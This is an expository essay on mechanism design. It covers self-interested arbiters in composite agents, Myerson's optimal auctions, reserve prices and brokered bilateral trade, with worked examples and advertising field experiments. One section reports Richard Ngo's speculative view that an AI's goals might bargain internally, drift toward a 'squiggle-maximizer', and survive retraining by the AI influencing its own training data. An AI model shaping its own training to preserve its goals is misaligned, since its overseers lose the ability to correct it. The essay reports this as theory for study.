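# Self-interested arbiters inside composite agents

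## An agent made of parts and the arbiter that allocates among them

A composite agent is an agent whose behaviour results from several components with different goals. Examples include a household whose members want different things from one income, a firm with rival divisions, a state with rival provinces and an AI system built from separate modules. Some economists and philosophers also describe a single human mind this way. The components, which some writers call subagents, compete for something scarce, such as money, time, energy or control over what the whole does next. In many composites, a particular party or procedure, called the arbiter, settles that competition. The arbiter may work for the good of the components, but it may also have its own goal, like an auctioneer who wants the highest possible revenue.

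A person with ten free hours a week may want both to finish a novel and to train for a marathon. Something in the person, such as a plan, a habit or a judgement made each evening, divides the hours between the two projects. A firm has the same structure, more visibly. When its software and hardware divisions both want next quarter's work from the only team of engineers, headquarters assigns it. In *An Economic Theory of Self-Control*, Shefrin and Thaler (1978) used this likeness to model a person as an organization. They could then apply to self-control the theory of agency, which deals with how one party gets another, with different interests, to act on its behalf.

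In both cases the arbiter takes in claims, applies a rule, and hands out resources or control. The economist Leonid Hurwicz formally defined this arrangement in 1960, according to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007). In what he called a mechanism, participants send messages to one another or to a message centre, and a rule set in advance assigns an outcome to every possible set of messages. Markets, majority votes, and dictatorships all fit the definition.

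### The basic terms

Suppose the software division would gain 10 units of profit from the engineers' time, the hardware division would gain 6, and neither gains anything while the team sits idle. The surplus is the total that the components and the arbiter gain compared with having no agreement. It is 10 if software gets the team and 6 if hardware does. A transfer is a payment, in money or any internal currency, that moves gain from one party to another. If software gets the team and pays hardware 4, software ends with 6 and hardware with 4, and the surplus is still 10. The surplus is also 10 if the payment goes to headquarters instead, so an arbiter does not reduce the surplus merely by collecting revenue.

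Headquarters may not know the 10 and the 6. Private information is what a component knows about its own needs or values but the arbiter does not. If headquarters asks each division how much it needs the team, and gives the team free of charge to whichever names the larger figure, both will exaggerate. A rule is incentive compatible when no component gains by misreporting its private information.

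A component may also be able to refuse the arbiter's terms. For example, software might be able to hire contractors and make a profit of 3 without the firm's engineers. That 3 is its outside option, the amount it gets if it refuses, and it reduces the surplus from assigning software the team from 10 to 7. A participation constraint is the requirement that each component get at least its outside option. Headquarters can therefore charge software at most 7, because at any higher price the division would do better with the contractors.

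Commitment is the ability to bind oneself in advance to rules one will later want to break. It matters because reports give the arbiter new information. Suppose headquarters promises a price of 5 and software truthfully reports a value of 10. Headquarters would now like to charge 7. If software expects this change, it has reason to understate its value from the start, so the promised rule is no longer incentive compatible.

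### What a component can pay with

Firms can move money or budget credits between divisions. Something like a transfer may also be possible between the novel and the marathon, even though no money is involved. The novel could get every evening this week, and training could have priority for the next two. Modules in an AI system might transfer computing time, and the parts of a mind might transfer attention. However, a promise of later priority is only as reliable as the commitment to keep it, and the novel's next deadline, a week later, will be a reason to break it.

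Even where payments are available, they can become unmanageably large. *Does the grand coalition form?* (2026), a theoretical study of how separate agents merge through successive binding agreements, recommends that software negotiators divide the long-term surplus of an agreement rather than the surplus of each period, because merging is then more likely to reach an efficient result. The transfers this requires grow like $1/(1-\delta)$, where $\delta$ is the weight an agent puts on the next period relative to the present one. Moving $\delta$ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies that factor by ten, so patient agents with a cap on what they can pay may be unable to follow this recommendation.

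Some composites have no transfers. In Alonso, Brocas and Carrillo (2014), *Resource allocation in the brain*, a central executive divides a fixed stock of processing resources among three brain systems, each concerned only with its own task. The executive knows the needs of the system that handles a basic motor skill, but the two that handle cognitive tasks know their needs privately. Extra resources never hurt a system, and the executive cannot make a system give up anything in return for them, so any rule that gave a system more for claiming more would invite inflated claims. The executive's best option is to cap each cognitive system's resources at a level that depends on the other's report but not on its own. Each cognitive system is guaranteed a minimum share and can get more only if the other needs less than its own guaranteed share.

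When the systems have private information, this rule leads the person to do simple cognitive tasks flawlessly and difficult ones much worse. With full information, the executive would instead spread a shortage over all the tasks, and the person would do each of them somewhat badly. Alonso and colleagues also show that a simple procedure gives the same allocation as the optimal exchange of reports. In this procedure, systems draw resources until they are satisfied or the executive stops supplying them.

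### Three kinds of arbiter

The simplest arbiter is a neutral rule with no goal that its allocations could advance, such as splitting the ten hours equally or tossing a coin. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) gives a more elaborate example. Each component in its model is a probability distribution over outcomes together with a measure of welfare, and the composite combines the distributions by logarithmic pooling, which amounts to a weighted geometric average. A component benefits from joining if its expected welfare is higher under the pooled probabilities than under its own. That condition resembles a participation constraint, although no party in the model receives anything for doing the pooling.

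A benevolent arbiter's goal is to maximize the components' total gain. Alonso and colleagues describe a central executive of this kind, which maximizes the sum of performance over the three tasks. They assume this aim and defend it as a reasonable first approximation. The brain-imaging studies they review provide evidence about whether something coordinates simultaneous tasks, but not about what it maximizes.

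Where transfers are possible, a benevolent arbiter can do more than set caps. In the early 1970s, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves devised a method for deciding on a shared project. Suppose three divisions are considering a data centre that costs 90, and they value it at 50, 30 and 20. The arbiter asks for their values and builds if the reports add up to more than the cost. Each division then pays the cost minus what the others reported, so the bills are 40, 20 and 10. A division's report affects its own bill only by determining whether the project goes ahead, so it does best to report its true value whatever the others do. However, the bills total only 70, which leaves 20 of the cost uncovered. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences names this failure to balance the budget as the method's main drawback.

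A self-interested arbiter pursues a payoff of its own, such as revenue. A headquarters that cared only about its own budget, and that knew software's value and outside option, would charge the full 7. Roger Myerson showed in 1981 that a revenue-seeking seller without that knowledge should sometimes refuse to sell. An arbiter that cannot collect payments may still prefer some allocations for reasons unrelated to the components' welfare. Brocas and Carrillo (2008) come close to this case in *The Brain as a Hierarchical Organization*. They model a brain with two systems that differ in what they know and how far ahead they look. The less informed system sets the rules, although it is itself a party to the conflict. One of its rules ties consumption to labour in every period, roughly as a person might allow themselves treats only after work.

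### The self-interested arbiter's problem

The same mathematics covers benevolent and self-interested arbiters; only the quantity to be maximized differs. Nobel Prize Outreach's *Mechanism design theory* lists social welfare, profit, a fair allocation and a sound environment as possible goals of a mechanism.

Let $\theta_i$ stand for the private information of component $i$, and $\theta$ for the list of all the components' information. The arbiter chooses an allocation rule $x(\theta)$ and a payment rule $t_i(\theta)$, where $t_i$ is what component $i$ pays the arbiter and a negative figure means a payment in the other direction. The component values an allocation at $v_i(x,\theta_i)$ and has an outside option worth $o_i$. If $A$ is the arbiter's own payoff, its problem is

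$$\max_{x,\,t}\ \mathbb{E}\big[A(x(\theta),\,t(\theta),\,\theta)\big]$$

subject to two conditions for every component $i$, every true $\theta_i$ and every possible false report $\theta_i'$:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[v_i(x(\theta),\theta_i)-t_i(\theta)\,\big|\,\theta_i\big]\ \ge\ o_i$$

$$\mathbb{E}\big[v_i(x(\theta),\theta_i)-t_i(\theta)\,\big|\,\theta_i\big]\ \ge\ \mathbb{E}\big[v_i(x(\theta_i',\theta_{-i}),\theta_i)-t_i(\theta_i',\theta_{-i})\,\big|\,\theta_i\big]$$

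Here $\theta_{-i}$ means everyone's information except $i$'s. The upper condition, the participation constraint, requires that a component that reports honestly expect at least its outside option. The lower one, incentive compatibility, requires that a component expect to do at least as well by reporting honestly as by lying. The allocation must also stay within the resources that exist. For an arbiter that maximizes revenue, $A$ is the sum of the payments $t_i$. For a benevolent arbiter, it is the sum of what the components keep, $v_i - t_i$, usually with the further condition that no outsider subsidizes the scheme. In a composite without transfers, every $t_i$ is zero. Alonso and colleagues use a stricter version, which requires honesty to be best whatever the others report, not just on average.

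We can consider only rules under which everyone tells the truth because of a theorem called the revelation principle, which shows that whatever an arbiter can achieve in equilibrium when others bluff, it can also achieve with honest reports. Suppose that in an existing budget process the software division always inflates its figure by half, and that this is its best response to the way headquarters decides. Headquarters could instead ask for an honest figure and inflate it by half on the division's behalf. The outcome would be the same, and the division would have no reason to lie, since a lie in the new process would have the same effect as a different bluff in the old one, which was no better for the division than inflating by half. The theorem does not rule out other, worse equilibria under the new rule.

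### Goals as subagents

Work on the goals of future AI systems raises the possibility that an arbiter inside a single mind has interests of its own. Richard Ngo's essay *Coalitional agency* treats an agent's goals as subagents, each pursuing its own interests with some awareness of its situation. The agent also has a meta-level goal of systematizing these goals, and bargaining between that goal and the others shapes what the agent comes to want. Ngo's companion essay, *Value systematization*, defines systematization as learning to represent earlier values as special cases of simpler and broader ones. His clearest human example is the utilitarian, who starts from much the same moral intuitions as other people and ends up caring mainly about maximizing welfare. Conservatism, Ngo's term for preserving the agent's existing values and goals, pulls against simplicity.

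The meta-level goal resembles a self-interested arbiter in that it seeks simplicity in the value system as a whole, which need not benefit the existing goals. Ngo has since explained that by conservatism he mainly means obligations to the interests of existing agents, or constraints that those interests impose, which makes it close to a participation constraint. He says that if the meta-level goal has an arbitrarily strong bargaining position, this constraint gives way and the agent becomes a "squiggle-maximizer", an AI whose values are so simple that they look absurd to humans, such as wanting as many copies as possible of some molecular shape. Outside pressure can also shift the bargaining. A subagent that shares human aims might gain influence from its ability to warn people about the others, even if it never did so.

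Ngo's account fits the formal problem only loosely, though. His meta-level goal bargains with the other goals instead of announcing a rule to them, and private information plays no explicit part. He acknowledges that he has not settled what would make an agreement between subagents binding when a later, better-informed version of the agent finds it disadvantageous. He tentatively answers that an agent that breaks its past self's promises can hardly expect its future self to keep the promises it makes now. He also raises a more basic objection, that training may change an AI's goals whatever bargain they have struck, and replies that AIs may come to influence their own training, for instance by producing the data for it. He calls the whole picture speculative and vague, and the essay reports no experiment. It is useful here because it gives an internal arbiter a definite aim other than the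 good of the parts. Positing such an arbiter may merely move the problem of explaining the agent one level inward, but that is a separate objection.

Any composite with an arbiter of this kind raises two questions. One is whether the composite maximizes the arbiter's goal. The constraints keep the arbiter from getting everything it wants, and its payoff may not be visible in the composite's behavior. An observer of the firm can see that the engineers are working on software, but not whether headquarters charged 2 or 7 for them.

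The other question is whether the composite looks like a single agent from outside. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) proposes calling a group a collective agent when treating its joint actions as rational and goal-directed successfully predicts its behaviour. The leading example is the actor-critic system, a common design in reinforcement learning, where software learns from rewards. The critic's only objective is to predict reward accurately, and the actor's only objective is to score well on the critic's predictions. Neither maximizes the true reward, but the pair behaves as if it did. A composite can therefore look like one agent with a goal that none of its parts has. Anything counts as rational if the observer assumes it is indifferent among all outcomes, so Jørgensen and colleagues reserve the label of non-trivial agent for something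 whose behaviour changes with its circumstances. For a composite with an arbiter, the corresponding test is whether one fixed ranking of outcomes could explain its choices as the options change, a question that John Wentworth's work on subagents also addresses.

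## How an arbiter gains by leaving surplus unrealized

An arbiter can collect payments without reducing the surplus, but if it does not know the components' values, the revenue it can raise this way is limited. To earn more, it has to change the allocation, either by leaving a resource idle when a component wants it or by giving it to a component that values it less than another does. In *Optimal Auction Design*, Myerson (1981) worked out which allocation rule earns a seller the most when each buyer privately knows what the good is worth to it. The seller corresponds to a self-interested arbiter and the buyers to components.

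### Why serving a low value is costly

Suppose only the software division wants the engineers, and it has no outside option. It values their time at 10 with probability 0.7 and at 6 with probability 0.3. Headquarters knows these odds but not the actual value. At a price of 6, the division always accepts and headquarters earns 6. At a price of 10, the division accepts seven times in ten and headquarters earns 7 on average. A headquarters that wants revenue therefore charges 10, and the engineers sit idle three times in ten even though the division would have gained 6 from their time.

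If headquarters knew the division's value, it would charge 10 when the value is 10 and 6 when it is 6. But it has to ask, and the division would always claim 6. Economists call each possible value a type. To serve the low type at a price of 6, headquarters must offer the high type the same price. Compared with always charging 10, this brings in 6 with probability 0.3, or 1.8 on average, but gives up 4 with probability 0.7, or 2.8 on average. Headquarters therefore does better by charging 10 and not serving the low type, which leaves an average surplus of 1.8 unrealized.

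### Virtual values

Myerson's model extends this reasoning to several components and a continuous range of values for one indivisible good. Each component's private information is a single number $v$, its value for the good. The arbiter does not know $v$ but knows its distribution $F$ and density $f$, where $F(v)$ is the probability that the value is $v$ or less. The values are independent, everyone cares only about average gains, and a component that stays out gets zero. The revelation principle allows Myerson to consider only rules under which components report truthfully.

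Let $x(v)$ be a component's chance of getting the good when it reports $v$, averaged over what the others might report, and let $t(v)$ be its average payment. It keeps $u(v)=v\,x(v)-t(v)$. A component whose true value is higher by a small amount $\varepsilon$ could also report $v$. It would face the same chance and the same payment, but would enjoy an extra $\varepsilon$ whenever it won, so it would keep $u(v)+\varepsilon\,x(v)$. An honest report must leave it at least that much. The same argument applied to a component that overstates its value limits the difference from above. What a component keeps must therefore rise with its value at the rate $x(v)$:

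$$u(v)=u(a)+\int_a^v x(s)\,ds$$

An arbiter interested in revenue leaves no surplus to the type with the lowest possible value, $a$, so $u(a)=0$. The chance $x(v)$ cannot fall as $v$ rises, because a higher type will pay more than a lower one for the same improvement in its chances.

The integral contains the cost of serving low types. If the arbiter serves type $s$ slightly more often, every type above $s$ keeps slightly more. The benefit, $s$, arises with density $f(s)$, while the extra gain goes to all higher types, whose total probability is $1-F(s)$. Dividing the cost by $f(s)$ and subtracting it from the benefit gives the virtual value:

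$$\varphi(v)=v-\frac{1-F(v)}{f(v)}$$

Hartline (2013), in *Optimal Mechanisms*, explains the deduction as an accounting device that charges the revenue lost on high values to the low values whose service causes the loss. At the top of the distribution there are no higher types, so the deduction disappears and virtual value equals value. Averaged over all types, the calculation yields Myerson's central result:

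$$\mathbb{E}[t(v)]=\mathbb{E}[\varphi(v)\,x(v)]$$

Summed over the components, expected revenue therefore equals the expected virtual value of the component the arbiter serves. If virtual values rise with true values, the arbiter maximizes expected revenue by collecting reports, converting them into virtual values, and giving the good to the component with the highest one, or to nobody if all are negative. The winner pays the lowest value it could have reported and still won. As in Clarke and Groves's method, components then do best by reporting honestly, because a winner's report does not set its own price. A benevolent arbiter could use the same procedure with true values in place of virtual ones.

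The theorem has a corollary called revenue equivalence. Any two procedures that allocate the good in the same way and leave the lowest type no gain bring in the same revenue on average, whatever form the payments take. An arbiter that has reduced the lowest type's gain to zero can therefore earn more only by changing who gets the good, which an observer may be able to see even when the payments are hidden.

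### A monopolist's marginal revenue

Virtual value corresponds to a monopolist's marginal revenue. In *The Simple Economics of Optimal Auctions*, Bulow and Roberts (1989) showed that the arbiter's problem is essentially that of a monopolist who charges different prices in different markets, as a cinema does when it sells cheaper tickets to students. A monopolist who lowers the price to reach one more customer gains that customer's payment but earns less from everyone who would have paid the old price. Marginal revenue is the net change.

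Bulow and Roberts treat a component as a market by plotting each possible value as a price and the probability that the component's value exceeds it as the quantity sold. For a value uniform on [0,1], a price of $1-q$ sells a quantity $q$. Revenue is $q-q^2$ and marginal revenue is $1-2q$. Since $q=1-v$, marginal revenue equals $2v-1$, the same result as Myerson's formula. A monopolist with no production costs stops selling when marginal revenue reaches zero, although the remaining customers would still pay something. For the same reason, an arbiter sets a reserve price, below which it refuses to allocate. The known share of customers that the monopolist turns away corresponds to the probability that the arbiter turns away a single component.

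### Two components and a reserve price

Suppose two components want the same good, and their values for it are independent and uniform on [0,1]. The arbiter has no use for the good. Without a reserve price, it can give the good to the component with the higher value and charge that component the lower value. On average, the higher value is 2/3 and the lower is 1/3, so the expected surplus is 2/3, of which the arbiter receives 1/3 and the components together keep 1/3.

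The virtual value $2v-1$ is negative below 1/2, so the revenue-maximizing reserve price is 1/2. Hartline calculates the expected revenue from three cases. A quarter of the time both values are below 1/2 and the arbiter receives nothing. Half the time exactly one is above 1/2, and that component pays 1/2. In the remaining quarter both are above 1/2, and the winner pays the lower value, which averages 2/3. Expected revenue is therefore $\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12+\tfrac14\cdot\tfrac23=\tfrac{5}{12}$, and by Myerson's theorem no other rule earns more.

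| | No reserve price | Reserve price of 1/2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surplus | 2/3 | 7/12 | −1/12 |
| Arbiter's revenue | 1/3 | 5/12 | +1/12 |
| Kept by the components | 1/3 | 1/6 | −1/6 |

The reserve price has two effects on revenue. When neither component reaches it, the arbiter loses a payment that would have averaged 1/6, which lowers its expected revenue by 1/24. When only one component reaches it, the average price rises from 1/4 to 1/2, which raises expected revenue by 1/8. The components lose twice the arbiter's net gain in total, and all of the lost surplus comes from the cases where neither reaches the reserve, since the higher price only transfers surplus to the arbiter.

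Even a benevolent arbiter may refuse to allocate the good, so refusal alone does not show self-interest. If the arbiter could use the good for something worth 0.2, a benevolent one that counted this use would refuse components with values below 0.2. A revenue-seeking one would refuse any component whose virtual value was below 0.2, which means any value below 0.6.

With more components, the best reserve price remains 1/2, but it matters less. Two uniform components both fall below it a quarter of the time, while five all do so about 3 percent of the time. The arbiter's gain from the reserve shrinks from 1/12 with two components to about 0.005 with five. *Revenue-Maximizing Auctions* (Roughgarden, 2016) presents a related theorem by Jeremy Bulow and Paul Klemperer. When the components are alike, adding one more and dropping the reserve price earns at least as much as setting the best reserve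 price for the original group. For example, three uniform components without a reserve bring in 1/2, compared with 5/12 for two with the best reserve. Deliberately leaving a resource idle should therefore matter most in composites where few components compete for it.

### Allocation to the wrong component

When components have different distributions, their virtual values may rank them differently from their true values. Suppose A's value is uniform on [0,1] and B's is uniform on [0,2]. Their virtual values are $2v-1$ and $2v-2$. If A's value is 0.8 and B's is 1.2, the virtual values are 0.6 and 0.4, so A gets the good even though B would gain 0.4 more from it. A pays 0.7, the value at which its virtual value would equal B's.

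The arbiter handicaps B because B's value could have been much higher than 1.2. If B could win easily by reporting 1.2, it would have little reason to report 1.9 when that was its true value. The handicap makes understatement less attractive by adding a risk of losing to A.

Giving the good to whichever of these two components values it more, at a price equal to the other's value, yields an average surplus of 13/12 and average revenue of 5/12. The revenue-maximizing rule lowers the surplus to 11/12 and raises revenue to 31/48. About four-fifths of the lost surplus comes from leaving the good idle, which happens a quarter of the time, when A's value is below 1/2 and B's is below 1. The rule gives the good to the wrong component an eighth of the time, but these mistakes lose less surplus because the two values are never more than 1/2 apart in those cases.

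Bulow and Roberts give a starker case, with A's value uniform between 0 and 10 and B's between 10 and 30, so B always values the good at least as much as A does. In an ordinary ascending auction, B always wins and pays 5 on average, the price at which A typically drops out. A minimum bid of 15 raises average revenue to 11.25 but leaves the good unsold a quarter of the time. The revenue-maximizing rule sets a reserve of 5 for A and 15 for B, and lets A win whenever A meets its reserve and B's value exceeds A's by less than 10. This rule earns about 12.08 on average and gives the good to A three times in sixteen. The good goes unsold only an eighth of the time, because A sometimes buys it when B's value is below B's reserve.

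### What the result assumes

The arbiter's gain from leaving surplus unrealized depends largely on the components' values being independent. Myerson gives an example in which two values, each either 10 or 100, tend to match. Both are 10 with probability 1/3, both are 100 with probability 1/3, and otherwise they differ. The arbiter sells to a component with the highest value and charges that full value. A component that reports 10 must also accept a bet in which it pays 30 if the other reports 100 and receives 15 if the other reports 10. If its value really is 10, the other's value is 10 with probability 2/3, so the bet is worth zero on average. If it is hiding a value of 100, the odds are reversed and the bet loses 15 on average, exactly what the lie would otherwise gain. The arbiter collects the entire surplus, 70 on average, and leaves none unrealized.

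Private information and self-interest therefore need not lead to waste when one component's report is evidence about another's value. But the scheme depends on large payments both to and from the arbiter. If the arbiter can never pay the components, its maximum revenue falls to 66⅔, and it again leaves the good unused when both values are 10. The scheme also has a second equilibrium in which both components always report 10, though Myerson notes that different payments can remove it.

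The bets also require components to be risk neutral, meaning they care only about their average gain. A risk-averse component would refuse a bet worth zero on average unless the arbiter compensated it, and Myerson expects less extreme rules in that case. Revenue equivalence also fails, because when winners pay their own bids, a risk-averse component bids closer to its true value to improve its chance of winning. The form of payment then affects revenue even if the allocation stays the same.

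Regularity is the condition that virtual value rises with true value. It can fail when a distribution has two clusters. In one of Hartline's examples, a value lies between 0 and 3 with probability 3/4 and between 3 and 8 with probability 1/4, spread evenly within each range. Virtual value reaches 2 at a value of 3 and then drops to −2 just above it. The arbiter would like to serve a component at 3 and refuse one at 3.5, but the component at 3.5 would then report 3. Myerson's solution, called ironing, gives every value within a range the same priority. Here that range is about 2.4 to 4.4. Ties within it can be broken at random, so a component with a value of 2.5 can win against an otherwise identical one with a value of 4.3.

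To choose a reserve price, the arbiter must also know the distribution of values. If it believes that values are uniform on [0,2] when they are really uniform on [0,1], it sets a reserve of 1 and practically never allocates the good. Myerson points out that such errors do not give components a reason to lie or stay away, because the rule remains incentive compatible whatever the true distribution is. They only reduce the arbiter's revenue and the composite's surplus. A benevolent arbiter does not need to estimate the distribution, because it gives the good to the component that reports the highest value.

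Bulow and Roberts point out two further assumptions. The first is that the arbiter can commit to not offering the good again after a refusal, even though it would then be tempted to offer it at a lower price. The second is that the components cannot trade afterwards. If A received the good and valued it at 0.8, and B valued it at 1.2, resale would give them 0.4 to share, and the arbiter's handicap would have less effect. Bulow and Roberts note that resale is itself a bargain between one buyer and one seller, so it may not correct every misallocation.

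### Reserve prices in advertising auctions

Online advertising provides field evidence because platforms auction very large numbers of similar items and can change reserve prices at will. *Reserve Prices in Internet Advertising Auctions* (Ostrovsky and Schwarz, 2023) reports a large experiment in which Myerson's theory guided the reserve prices for search advertisements. The experiment took place at Yahoo in 2008, when the company's reserve price was 10 cents a click for every search term. Revenue rose substantially after the reserve prices changed. Roughgarden describes the design and the size of the effect, drawing on the 2009 working paper.

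Ostrovsky and Schwarz estimated the distribution of advertisers' values for each of roughly half a million search terms. Yahoo's auction did not make honest bidding optimal, so they had to infer the values from past bids by assuming advertisers were playing a particular equilibrium. They then calculated the best reserve price for each term, which for many terms was 30 or 40 cents. Yahoo's management cautiously adopted the average of the old and calculated prices. Revenue rose by several percent, and the new prices were especially effective for valuable search terms with fewer than six bidders, as expected from the theory. Roughgarden adds that moving only halfway captures most of the possible gain, because revenue changes little near the best reserve price. With a single uniform component, for example, a reserve of 1/4 earns three-quarters of the maximum.

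*Optimizing Reserve Prices in Display Advertising Auctions* reports a larger effect in auctions for advertising space on web pages. In a field experiment at a major publisher, setting reserve prices raised revenue by 35 percent compared with having none. This figure is not directly comparable with Yahoo's, since Yahoo already had a reserve price and moved only part of the way to the recommended one. The paper also presents evidence that advertisers need a minimum number of impressions to reach a large enough audience. Myerson's model has no such requirement, since each component in it wants only a single good.

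Both experiments support the prediction about the arbiter's revenue. They provide much weaker evidence about lost surplus, because higher revenue does not show how much the unsold space was worth to the advertisers who failed to get it. *Optimizing cluster-based randomized experiments under a monotonicity assumption* (2018) notes that a higher reserve may improve revenue, but that too high a reserve leaves advertising opportunities unsold. It adds that platforms monitor estimates of bidders' welfare as well as revenue.

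Even the effect on revenue is hard to measure when advertisers face different reserve prices, as the theory recommends when their distributions differ. *A Field Guide to Personalized Reserve Prices* (2016) warns that even short tests of such prices can lead to wrong conclusions. Raising one advertiser's reserve price reduces the competition facing the others, so bidders whose reserve prices have not changed are not a clean comparison group. Advertisers with fixed budgets may also change their bids when reserve prices rise.

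## Loss from private information and loss from the arbiter's own aims

When an arbiter holds the good itself, as Myerson's seller does, private information alone causes no loss, because a benevolent arbiter can give the good to the component that reports the highest value. But private information can cause a loss when one component already has the resource and another wants it. For example, hardware may have the engineers this quarter although software would gain more from them, and headquarters may be able to move the team only on terms that both divisions accept. *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (Myerson and Satterthwaite, 1983) showed that private information then destroys part of the surplus even if the arbiter wants nothing for itself, and that a profit-seeking arbiter destroys more. Both results come from one model, so we can measure the two losses in the same units.

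### The loss from private information

In the model, a seller owns an indivisible object worth $c$ to the seller and $v$ to a buyer. Each knows only their own value and regards the other's as an independent random draw. Each cares only about their expected gain and can refuse to take part after learning their own value. In the main example, both values are uniform on [0,1].

The first best transfers the object whenever $v$ exceeds $c$. Let $z=v-c$ be the gap between the values. It has density $1-z$ between 0 and 1, so a rule that transfers the object only when the gap is at least $g$ produces an expected surplus of

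$$S(g)=\int_g^1 z(1-z)\,dz=\frac{(1-g)^2(1+2g)}{6}$$

With $g=0$, this is 1/6.

The seller has reason to overstate $c$ and the buyer to understate $v$. One way to make both honest is to have the buyer pay $c$ and the seller receive $v$, so that neither report affects the price its author faces. The arbiter then pays out $v-c$ on every trade and loses 1/6 on average, which is as much as the trades are worth. Myerson and Satterthwaite show that no cheaper method exists. Honest reporting requires leaving gains to high-value buyers and low-value sellers, so in the arbiter's accounts the buyer's value counts only as its virtual value, $2v-1$, and the seller's value counts double, as $2c$. The arbiter's expected balance, meaning payments received minus payments made, is therefore at most

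$$R(g)=\int_g^1 (2z-1)(1-z)\,dz=\frac{(1-g)^2(4g-1)}{6}$$

If no outsider will cover a deficit, the rule has to skip some worthwhile trades. Trades with the smallest gaps add the least to the surplus and cost the arbiter the most, so the second-best rule drops them first. The deficit disappears when $g$ reaches 1/4. The surplus is then 9/64, which is 5/192, or about 16 percent, below the first best because of private information.

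No other bargaining procedure can do better, because the average gap among completed trades must be at least 1/2 under any rules, whereas trading every time $v$ exceeds $c$ would give an average gap of only 1/3. More generally, Myerson and Satterthwaite prove that no procedure can achieve the first best whenever the two ranges of possible values overlap and every value in each range has positive density. Without the density condition, the first best is sometimes achievable. For example, if the seller's value is either 1 or 4 and the buyer's is either 0 or 3, a fixed price of 2 achieves every worthwhile trade.

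The buyer and seller can achieve the second best in the uniform example without an arbiter. In a game that Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson studied, the buyer and seller name prices simultaneously and trade at the average if the buyer's price is higher. In one equilibrium the seller names $\tfrac23c+\tfrac14$ and the buyer names $\tfrac23v+\tfrac1{12}$, so they trade exactly when $v-c$ is at least 1/4. The game has many other equilibria, as Loertscher and Niedermayer (2012) note in *Fee-Setting Mechanisms*, but none produces a larger surplus.

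### The further loss from the broker's aims

Now suppose the two can trade only through a broker, an arbiter that can pay or collect money but cannot keep the object. Each trade adds $2z-1$ to the broker's expected balance, so a profit-maximizing broker arranges no trade with a gap below 1/2. It can do this by offering the seller $v-\tfrac12$ and charging the buyer $c+\tfrac12$, using each side's report to set the other's price. If $c$ is 0.2 and $v$ is 0.9, the seller receives 0.4, the buyer pays 0.7 and the broker keeps 0.3.

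Under this rule, only one pair in eight trades, compared with nine in 32 under the second best and half under the first best. The surplus falls to 1/12, of which the broker keeps 1/24 and each trader keeps 1/48. Compared with the second best, the traders together lose 19/192. The broker receives 8/192 of that, and the remaining 11/192 is the fall in total surplus.

| Arbiter's aim | Knows both values? | Surplus | Arbiter keeps | Each trader keeps |
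|---|---|---|---|---|
| Components' gain | Yes | 1/6 | 0 | 1/12, if they share equally |
| Components' gain | No | 9/64 | 0 | 9/128 |
| Own profit | No | 1/12 | 1/24 | 1/48 |
| Own profit | Yes | 1/6 | 1/6 | 0 |

The last row describes a broker that knows both values. It can buy at exactly $c$, sell at exactly $v$ and keep the difference, as Zhang (2017) points out in *Resolving Informational Inefficiencies In Bilateral Trade*. It would lose the whole gain from any worthwhile trade it blocked, so it blocks none. The traders gain nothing, but the total surplus is as large as under a benevolent arbiter with the same knowledge. The further loss of 11/192 therefore arises only when the broker is both self-interested and less than fully informed.

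This result also requires transfers. Suppose the manager at headquarters knows that the engineers are worth 10 to software and 6 to hardware, and would personally gain 1 from a successful hardware launch. If the manager can charge for the engineers, she does best by selling them to software for 10. If she can't, she gives them to hardware, and the total gain is 7 instead of 10. Self-interest thus distorts the allocation if the arbiter lacks information or cannot collect payments, and otherwise only redistributes the surplus.

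### Partly informed arbiters

An arbiter can make efficient trade possible without knowing the traders' exact values. In one of Zhang's examples, the broker knows only whether each value lies in the bottom, middle or top third of [0,1]. When the seller is in the bottom third and the buyer in the top third, the broker buys at 1/3 and sells at 2/3. It uses this profit to subsidize trade when both are in the same third, where the original problem recurs on a smaller scale. Every worthwhile trade takes place, and the broker still earns 1/54 on average. If it knew only which half each value was in, any such scheme would lose money.

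A broker that could run this scheme might still prefer a more profitable one, but Zhang finds that better information can benefit the traders as well as a profit-seeking broker. For example, if the broker in the uniform case learns whether each trader's value is in the lower or upper half of its range, its most profitable rule raises the surplus from 4/48 to 5/48. The broker receives half of this surplus and the two traders share the other half, so both sides gain. The traders' gain eventually disappears as the broker's information improves, because a fully informed broker leaves them nothing.

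The arbiter can also learn about one component from another when their values are correlated. Jacques Crémer and Richard McLean showed in 1985 that a seller can then extract all the surplus under certain conditions, using bets like those in Myerson's example with two matching values. Roughly, each type must hold distinctive beliefs about the other components' values, so that the arbiter can offer a bet that is fair to that type but unfavourable to any type imitating it.

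In the earlier example, the software division values the engineers at 10 with probability 0.7 and at 6 otherwise. Without further information, headquarters charges 10 and leaves the engineers idle three times in ten. Suppose hardware's report indicates software's value correctly with probability 0.8, whether that value is high or low. Headquarters can now offer the engineers for 6 if software also accepts a bet. The bet pays software 4/3 when hardware's report indicates a low value and costs it 16/3 when the report indicates a high one. A low-value division breaks even on average. A high-value division loses 4 on average, which is what it would save by claiming a low value. Headquarters can therefore charge each type its full value and never leave the engineers idle.

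If hardware's report is right only 51 percent of the time, the same method works, but the division must risk 102 to win 98. When the correlation is weak, the scheme is therefore especially vulnerable to the limits on payment and the risk aversion that can defeat Myerson's bets. Preston McAfee and Philip Reny extended the method to continuous values, and Zhang notes that it is unclear whether trade can still be efficient when payments are limited.

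### How large each loss can be

*Gains-from-Trade in Bilateral Trade with a Broker* (Hajiaghayi, Hajiaghayi and colleagues, 2024) examines what share of the first best remains when a broker with no information about individual values chooses its most profitable rule. If the values are uniformly distributed over any two ranges, at least half remains. This bound cannot be improved, because exactly half remains when both values are uniform on [0,1]. For general distributions, the share can be arbitrarily close to zero, even if both traders have the same distribution or the broker knows one of the two values.

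A simplified version of their construction shows how this can happen. Suppose everyone knows that the seller's value is 1. The buyer's value exceeds $x$ with probability $1/x$ for any $x$ between 1 and 1,000, and equals 1,000 with probability 1/1,000. A broker that buys at 1 and sells at $p$ earns $p-1$ with probability $1/p$, or $1-1/p$ on average. This average increases with $p$, so the broker charges 1,000 and sells only once in a thousand attempts. The average surplus is about 1, while the first best is about 6.9. A higher maximum value makes the ratio worse.

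A benevolent arbiter would set the price at 1 and lose nothing, even though it knows no more about the buyer than the broker does. Private information therefore causes a loss here only when a self-interested arbiter responds to it.

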